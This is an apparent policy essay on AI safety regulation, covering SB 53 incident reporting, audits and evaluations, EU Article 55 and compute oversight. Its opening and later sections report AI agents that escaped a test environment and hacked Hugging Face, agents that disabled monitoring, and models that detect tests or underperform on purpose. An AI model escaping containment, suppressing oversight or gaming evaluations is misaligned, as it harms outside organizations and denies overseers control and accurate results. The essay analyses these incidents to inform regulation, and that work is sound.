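In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

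It is not clear that this counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53, though most people would call it one. The agents entered another company's servers, but nobody is reported to have stolen OpenAI's weights. No death, injury or billion-dollar loss is known, so the three kinds of incident that require a victim do not apply.

The remaining ground is deception of the developer. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and the state could argue that this subverted those controls. But the statute requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and bypassing a control is not obviously deception. The state's case would be much stronger if the agents hid their traffic from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI could also invoke the exception for evaluations, but this would probably fail because a test of hacking skill is not designed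 to make a model deceive its developer. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk looks easier to meet. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

The models would also have to be frontier models, which outsiders often cannot confirm.

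If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on the day it announced it, the report to the Office of Emergency Services was due by 5 August. The public announcement would not have replaced that report. Under the New York and Illinois rules, which were not yet in force, the deadline would have been 24 July. Both states define the incident in the same words as California, so the same doubts about whether the duty applied would have arisen. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state, so it might not cover an unreleased model.

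The other case concerns a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of access to the portal in August and reported it on 10 September. Suppose a frontier model got in by itself. None of the four definitions of a critical safety incident mentions privacy, so even a leak of medical records would count only if it led to injury or a catastrophic loss, or if the model deceived OpenAI in the process.

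If the event did qualify, a report on 10 September would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline if OpenAI discovered the incident at any point in August. Either way, the report would have gone to American state officials. None of these statutes requires a developer to tell the victim, whether that is Hugging Face or the Australian government, although data breach laws may.

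In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This less dramatic event fits the statute better because it happened in ordinary use and was aimed at the developer's own supervision. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

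### What the first year produced

There is no official count of incidents yet. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report by January 2027. The law allows only anonymized, combined figures, so readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies had them.

It is hard to credit SB 53 for the published frameworks, because the legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing such documents voluntarily. The law did make it unlawful for a large developer to drop or ignore its framework, but that change produces less new information than one might expect from a year of mandatory disclosure.

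California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The complaint alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI responds that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Even if the figures are right, they don't prove that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule. The company may have reported some incidents in confidence, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the statute may not have required a report on any of the incidents.

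That is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because catastrophes are rare and a regulator that hears only about them will learn very little. Near misses are more common and do less harm, and a regulator could base a later rule on one, such as an intrusion by agents that did limited damage. A broad definition need not bury a small office in trivial reports. Even 80 incidents in a year from one of the largest developers would be fewer than two a week, and the office could sort them by severity.

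Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors, who support the law, call it "a critical first step" and say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident reports. They say the state must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and must strengthen the organizations that evaluate models. They also note that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws or entering outside databases. One of the authors has since taken a job at the Office of Emergency Services, and another at Anthropic.

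### Who should write the standard

Critics object that SB 53 holds developers to standards they wrote themselves. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law "falls far short" of the protection the public needs from catastrophic risks, and notes that AI companies have repeatedly said their most advanced systems may pose such risks.

SB 53 also gives a careful company a legal reason to promise less. Suppose Developer A's framework promises that two outside laboratories will each test every new model for 200 hours. If one of them tests for only 150, A has broken the law. If the framework instead promises outside testing "where appropriate", A can hardly break that promise. New York's requirement of detail works against this incentive, and the Carnegie paper lists the level of detail in frameworks as another choice California faces.

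The counterargument is that a state-written standard could easily be worse, because the companies know their models best, their methods change within months, and a statute that named particular tests in 2025 might already require the wrong ones. Publication also puts some pressure on developers, because researchers, customers and rivals can read a weak framework, and a large developer that weakens its own must publish its reasons.

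This is a good argument against fixing the details of dangerous-capability tests in law, but a poor one against minimum standards for things engineers already understand. Even without a mature science of AI evaluation, a state can require that a test of hacking skill has no route to the internet, that someone watches the agents while it runs, and that the company can switch them off. Bonta's complaint describes an exploitable test environment and poor monitoring, which are roughly the failures such rules would address. If the allegations are right, a basic containment rule would have been more useful in July than a longer framework.

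### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November Governor Newsom released recommendations that would move California well beyond disclosure. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Under the recommendations, the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

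The sources differ on who would have to meet the baseline. The governor's statement applies it to all AI companies, whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the duties cover only major developers, a firm like Developer B might keep its exemption from most safety duties.

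The proposals on reporting would repair some of the weaknesses that the year's incidents exposed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them:

- developers would report more kinds of safety incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical ones;
- whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees;
- developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate the development of AI;
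- developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

Widening the range of incidents matters more than shortening the deadline. A shorter deadline alone would do little in a case like Hugging Face, where it is unclear whether the event counts as a reportable incident. How much the wider range helps will depend on whether legislators include a loss of control that injures nobody.

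The disclosure of computing power relates to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations would let the state cap this practice. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, describes the cap as a limit on how much computing power a company may devote to AI that does AI research. The state could not enforce such a cap without knowing how much computing power companies use this way, so this disclosure would directly support a restriction. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the whole package much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose.

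None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of seats in each house and expects the greater danger to come from the courts.

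The recommendations would also let the state halt a model in an emergency. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

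Officials can use such a power only if they hear about the danger in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a report filed under California's current 15-day deadline could have arrived more than 12 days after the attack ended. Even a 48-hour deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion almost as soon as it began. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored the signs.

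## Requiring evaluations and independent audits

Disclosure laws mostly rely on developers to check themselves. A legislature that wants an outside check has to decide what it is for, because words like "testing" and "verification" cover three different purposes.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether the protections around the model withstand attacks. A *compliance audit* checks whether the company did what the law or its own safety framework requires.

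Suppose Developer A worries that its model could help someone make a pathogen. For a capability evaluation, it could give one group of biology students a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, give a second group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. For a safeguard evaluation, it could pay people to spend three weeks trying to trick the ordinary version into answering dangerous requests. A compliance auditor would read A's framework, see that A committed to running both tests before every release, and ask for the contracts, dates and results.

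A good result on one check is weak evidence about the others. A model with alarming knowledge may have excellent safeguards, and an auditor may find that a developer met every commitment in its framework even though those commitments were too weak.

### When, by whom and with what access

The table gives the arrangement that makes most sense for each check.

| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation | Compliance audit |
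|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before internal use, and again as the model improves | Before release, then continuously | Every year, and after a serious incident |
| By whom | The developer and outsiders, with a public body for weapons | Mainly outsiders | An outsider with no stake in the result |
| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards | The version customers get, and details of its filters | Unredacted documents, logs and staff |
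| What a bad result could trigger | Stronger safeguards or a restricted release | A delay until the company closes the gap | Publication, correction or a penalty |

Before training there is no model to evaluate, so a regulator can only ask for a security plan and forecasts based on smaller models. But waiting until release to evaluate the model is too late to prevent harm from internal use or testing, as the Hugging Face incident showed. If the developer publishes the model's weights, release is also the last chance to act, since nobody can recall the copies.

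The developer's staff know best how to bring out a model's full capabilities, but they also have the most to gain from a low score on a dangerous task. Outside evaluators have less to gain but usually know the model less well. A public body can use secret information about weapons that a private evaluator should not have.

The reliability of a test result depends largely on the tester's access to the model. A tester who finds no dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough, a problem called *under-elicitation*. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of five. A single-attempt test will usually miss this ability, but the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Real attackers can make more than five attempts and give the model better tools, more time to reason or extra training, so a test without these underestimates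 the danger.

A law can require tests without attaching any consequence to the results. This makes sense while testing methods are new, because the tests produce evidence and a useless one does little harm. If a bad result blocks a release, someone has to set a passing score, and a company that chooses both the test and the score is unlikely to fail.

### How the EU connects tests to decisions

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model, including Developer A and Developer B. Providers must evaluate their models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also conduct and document *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

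The Article does not specify any particular test. The details are in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code from July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A provider may rely on the Code to show compliance until an official European standard exists. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

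If Developer A signs the Code, it has to go through roughly these steps, most of which are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025):

1. For each major risk, A defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. A evaluates the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody thought to look for.
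3. A has independent outside evaluators assess the model too, unless an exemption applies.
4. A estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin for such things as under-elicitation and safeguards that users get around.
5. If the risk is not acceptable, A must not proceed. It has to restrict or withhold the model, add protections and repeat the assessment.
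6. Before the model goes on the market, A sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
7. After release, A gives an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.

Step 5 goes further than anything in the state laws because it connects a test result to a decision about release. But A defines the tiers, chooses the margin and decides what is acceptable. A sends the report in step 6 to the AI Office before release but does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission has, however, been able to intervene since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, access to models and even recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

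According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires testers to match the abilities of likely attackers, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools and more computing time, and to minimize deception by the model during the test. These requirements are meant to prevent under-elicitation, in which a test understates what a model can do.

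The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of adequate access for outside evaluators, including access to a model's internal signals and its *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. Companies have often given evaluators much less access, which makes the evaluators' tests less rigorous.

A developer can skip outside evaluation before release in two cases, one of which is when the model is at least as safe as another model whose safety is already established. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar protections to a smaller one. This seems reasonable as long as the smaller model has no ability that the larger one lacks.

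The other exemption covers a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This is harder to defend, because a developer influences how hard the search is. If Developer A offers five days of access, a low fee and a contract that forbids publication, good evaluators may well decline. The AI Office would then have to decide whether A's efforts were reasonable, and it should consider the terms A offered as well as how many evaluators A approached.

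The Code protects evaluators after a model's release. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. It also may not train its models on their test questions without permission, because a model that has seen the questions can appear more capable or safer than it is.

### Illinois audits the company

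Illinois has made the compliance audit compulsory. SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works, and compares it with the audit rules for online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act.

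From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. For instance, if Developer B's revenue rose to $900 million in 2027, B would qualify at the start of 2028 and have to hire an auditor from 31 March.

The text from the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies or notes. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls.

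If an outside laboratory did fewer hours of testing than Developer A's framework promised, an auditor with the invoices and logs should easily find the shortfall. Without an audit, the state would probably never learn of it unless an employee reported it. But a vague framework gives the auditor almost nothing to compare with the facts, so it limits the audit as well as the developer's duties.

The audit also omits the duty to report critical safety incidents, because it covers only the section of the law on frameworks, release reports and honesty. An auditor may still come across a hidden incident, since the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but the text does not require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident on time.

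Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. SB 315 does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and a bad audit does not stop a release. It mainly helps the attorney general, customers and journalists identify problems to investigate.

That is still a real change from voluntary practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared leading developers and found two frameworks that did not mention internal or external audits. It found no public framework for three other companies.

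### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills about the people who check AI, CIO Dive reported, but neither requires developers to hire them.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state law without registering. The auditor's report must describe what the audit left out and any important gaps in the evidence or access. This disclosure is useful because a report that finds no problems can otherwise look the same whether the auditor saw half the documents or all of them.

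SB 813 creates a second status, the *independent verification organization*, for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models themselves. The bill gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for this status (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider, among other things, whether an organization has enough technical staff and is free from control by the company it assesses.

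Legislators weakened SB 813 considerably before it became law. In the first version that dealt with AI, certifying a model would have given its developer a defense in a lawsuit over harm. The next version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

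The final version is better. If a certificate protected companies from lawsuits, they would most value the certifier that approved them most readily, and could afford to pay it a great deal. Under the final rule, a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a careless one.

Dropping a proposed standards commission had a less obvious benefit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June version in which a new state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and "advanced" standards for going beyond it. Under the enacted law, there is no such commission, and the agency only sets criteria for the verifiers, who propose their own methods. About two months after Newsom signed the law, he recommended that the state set baseline standards after all.

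### Whether test results can carry legal weight

The most basic problem is that some tests can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

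If a law required approval for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, METR could tell the regulator that a weak model was below the threshold. For the strongest models, which are the reason to have the law, it could say only that the time horizon was 16 hours or more. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to pay skilled people to complete them first to establish how long they take. This limit applies to measuring a model's general ability to work independently, so it doesn't invalidate tests of specific capabilities, such as knowledge about pathogens.

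Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test above a random real case about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 92% for the human baseline. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better.

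If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a regulator can no longer assume that it behaves the same way in ordinary use, although recognition alone does not prove that it behaves differently. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. An AI developer could create this problem unintentionally, because training that rewards good behavior in tests could teach a model to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

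This problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it tries to escape supervision. A capability test will underestimate a model that deliberately does badly, though fine-tuning the model on the task can sometimes reveal the hidden ability. Compliance audits are hardly affected, because the auditor examines people and records.

Safeguard tests also have a statistical limit. If 1,000 attempts to break a filter all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts by users could produce about 300 successes. Testers also rarely think of every method users will try.

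Tests can also do damage themselves, a worse problem that emerged in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Random Lengths News, which carried the governor's announcement in November, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. A law that requires more tests of hacking ability will increase this risk, so it should also regulate how developers and evaluators conduct the tests.

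Evaluations are still useful. Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence that a model has it, though a test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. Legislators can therefore let a bad result trigger duties automatically, but require more than a single good result before lifting them.

### What a test facility would need

A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to meet containment rules before it begins work. A comparable rule for tests of autonomous hacking might require:

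- simulated targets, with no network route to real ones, and an outside engineer who confirms this before the run starts;
- passwords and accounts that work nowhere else;
- a person who watches the run and can stop it, using controls that the model cannot reach;
- logs on a separate machine, so that the model cannot alter the record;
- protection against theft for the model, since the version under test may have no safeguards;
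- a duty to report any escape, even if nobody suffers harm.

Most of these measures are ordinary security engineering, but they cost money, and protecting the weights is hard for small evaluators. If Developer A must send an outside evaluator a version of its model that will answer questions about pathogens, the evaluator's office needs security nearly as good as A's. The simplest solution is for the evaluator to work at A's premises or through a controlled connection, which the EU Code allows, but then A can see what the evaluator is doing.

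Isolation also makes a test less realistic. A model may easily recognize that it is being tested if the simulated company has twelve employees, no email history and no internet connection. Developers can add detail to the simulation and replay records of ordinary use with the real connections removed. They will still have to monitor the model after release, because no sealed environment contains everything it will encounter outside.

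### When the company pays its auditor

In all of these schemes, the developer can choose and pay the outsider who checks it. Financial auditing has long had the same conflict of interest, and its record is mixed.

The best-known failure is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen could have lost both fees by objecting to Enron's accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audits.

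Companies still choose and pay their auditors under that system. The Board found that in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But financial auditing has settled standards, licensed professionals and a dedicated inspector, all of which are much less developed in AI auditing.

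A field experiment on pollution provides better evidence about cause. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered. A smokestack is also much easier to measure than an AI model.

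The two American states have adopted only some of these lessons.

| Rule | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with a financial interest in the developer | Barred | Barred if it could impair independence |
| Auditing one's own earlier work | No specific rule | Barred |
| Former employee of the developer on the audit team | No specific rule | Barred for 12 months if the person worked on the subject of the audit |
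| Seeking a job with the developer | No specific rule | Barred during the audit |
| State assigns the auditor | No | No |

Illinois also forbids developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, as California's SB 813 does for verification organizations. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may supply some of the missing rules. Licensed accountants in California can meet AB 1405's independence requirements by following those of their own profession.

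A fixed fee doesn't fully protect an auditor's independence, because auditors know the developer can still hire someone else next year. California also relaxed its limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final text lets them start negotiating as soon as their part in the audit is over. A state that applied the Gujarat result would assign auditors from an approved list and pay them with money it collects from developers. Illinois will charge large developers a fee from 1 January 2027, and California's registry, due by 2029, could be a starting point for the list.

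### Too few qualified people

The main difficulty is finding qualified, independent auditors, even though perhaps only a dozen companies worldwide will need an annual audit at first. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier model safety, and most of those people work for the developers or used to. California's 12-month rule therefore excludes some of the best candidates. The rule is still worth having, because a developer's former safety manager should not be the first person to judge its safety program, and that person could audit a competitor immediately.

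The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told California legislators that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The state agency estimated that oversight under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 registered auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small research group might not be able to.

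That could leave the field to firms that are good at checking procedures and less good at testing models. This is tolerable for compliance audits, which examine records and controls, but it would be a mistake to let such firms certify that a model is safe. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors want California to build a "robust verification ecosystem". The cheapest way to start would be to let non-profit and university evaluators register at a reduced fee.

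### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a developer for months, with access similar to an employee's, instead of arriving with a list of tests shortly before a release. This addresses several of the difficulties above, because the evaluator can see how the company uses its models internally, which tests it repeated until the score improved and which concerns it left out of the report. The evaluator can also watch a model do ordinary work, when there are fewer signs that it is being tested.

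Developers themselves have moved toward stricter outside checks. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would require large developers to engage independent evaluators regularly. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it, the evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. In the review, the evaluator would state whether it disagreed with the company's overall risk judgment and whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would generally be free to publish criticism, including of the company's conduct during the review, as long as it protected confidential information. This goes further than Illinois, where the developer publishes the auditor's report after making its own redactions.

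In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was embedded outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to that step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Both commitments are voluntary, and neither the state laws nor Article 55 requires an embedded evaluator. The nearest official proposal is California's November recommendation of independent testing at every stage, which would probably require outsiders on the premises. Newsom has also ordered state agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

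An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, limits this risk by rotating them. The inspectors are also public employees, so a plant's owner cannot dismiss them, and they report to an agency that can shut the plant. An embedded evaluator under a voluntary agreement has neither protection unless the contract provides it. A legislature that made the practice compulsory would have to decide who appoints the evaluators, who can remove them, and whom they must tell about dangers the company wants to keep quiet.

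## Holding chips, clouds and data centers to account

Auditors and embedded evaluators can only check developers that the state knows about. But even a company that publishes nothing needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity to train a frontier model. These are hard to hide, so some legislators want to use them to find and, if necessary, control dangerous AI projects.

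Most data center bills instead aim to hold owners accountable for what the buildings cost the public in electricity, water and tax revenue. Some bills contain both safety rules and cost rules, but the two require different information.

### How many chips a frontier model takes

Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, but in a long training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, one H100 does about 400 trillion operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

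| H100 chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 3,900 | 1 megawatt |
| 17,900 | 164 | 25 megawatts |
| 32,500 | 90 | 46 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 | 140 megawatts |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, twice the chip's own rating, to allow for the rest of the server and the cooling. Newer chips do the same work in less time and with less electricity.

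Suppose Developer B rents 6,500 chips from each of five cloud providers for a 90-day training run. Together the chips perform 10^26 FLOP, but each provider's share is only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report only runs above 10^26 FLOP on their own chips, none of the five would have to report this one.

Splitting a run is technically harder because chips ordinarily exchange corrections to the model every few seconds, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps between exchanges. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 300-billion-parameter model is 600 gigabytes, which takes 48 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link, a tolerable delay once an hour. B could also avoid needing links between sites by training at one provider for 18 days on 32,500 chips, saving the model and continuing at the next.

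A government office could add up the five parts if every provider reported to it and the reporting threshold were low enough to cover each part. It would also need to know who owns each customer, because B could rent through five subsidiaries with different names.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the computing the customer does. For example, 6,500 H100s running for 90 days can do at most 5 × 10^25 operations. The provider can also measure power use and network traffic. Training typically keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady level for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls during the day with the number of users.

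A cloud provider usually cannot see the training data or the model's design, because customers encrypt their files and contracts restrict access to them. It may not know whether the chips are training one large model or forty small ones, or whether the data are pathogen genomes or restaurant reviews. It can tell the government that a customer could have trained a frontier model, but the government then has to ask the customer whether it did.

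### The cloud-customer rule of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for companies that rent out computing over the internet. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes a "Customer Identification Program" for these providers and a duty to report some foreign training runs. In practice it would have worked roughly like this:

1. The provider collects identifying details from each customer, such as name, address and means of payment.
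2. It verifies them and works out whether the customer is foreign.
3. It keeps records and makes sure that foreign resellers of its service run the same checks.
4. If it knows that a foreign customer is training a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks, it reports the customer's identity and information about the training run to Commerce.
5. Commerce can restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or in countries where people often use American clouds for attacks.

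Step 4 is the weak point, because a provider that cannot see what its chips are computing will rarely know what a customer is training. The proposal also defined such models only broadly and left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical parameters later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. If Developer B is an American company, the reporting duty would not have applied to its split run.

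The proposal, published as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), relied on Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, for the identity checks and on Executive Order 14110 for the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the direct basis for those reports. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register still cites Order 13984 among the steps taken under a continuing national emergency, so Commerce could probably still adopt the identity checks. But Commerce had not finalized the proposal by early 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. American cloud providers therefore still have no general federal duty to identify foreign customers or report their training runs.

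### Reporting large clusters

A developer that owns its data centers has no cloud provider to report it, so a law that relied only on reports from cloud providers would miss some of the largest companies. A law can instead require the owner of any large cluster to register it. Executive Order 14110 also did this, for clusters in one data center with fast internal links and a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

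The threshold was too high to cover every site that could train a frontier model, because a cluster of 32,500 chips can train one in 90 days. It would have to be about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second to cover any cluster that could reach 10^26 FLOP in that time at 40% utilization. A useful registration would list the owner, the address, the number and type of chips, the power capacity, the main tenants and any fast links to other sites.

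Commerce later considered tiers based on cluster size for foreign buyers. Under a draft export rule described in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had quick approval. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and allow American officials to inspect their sites. An organization with 200,000 or more of these chips in one country would have needed government-to-government security assurances and investment in American AI infrastructure. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026. Unlike the investment condition, the inspections were relevant to safety, because without them officials would have to rely on the owner's count of its chips.

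### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act addresses chip smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would require exporters to equip the most advanced chips with location verification and to tell the Commerce Department if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 8 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometers of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is plausibly in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, because a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, could not reply in under 17 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed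 it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on a different machine closer to the server, and it cannot locate a chip that stays offline.

The act is not law. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying in November to add its provisions to the annual defense bill. They also report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

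### Renting restricted chips overseas

A government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. The export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there served customers in China.

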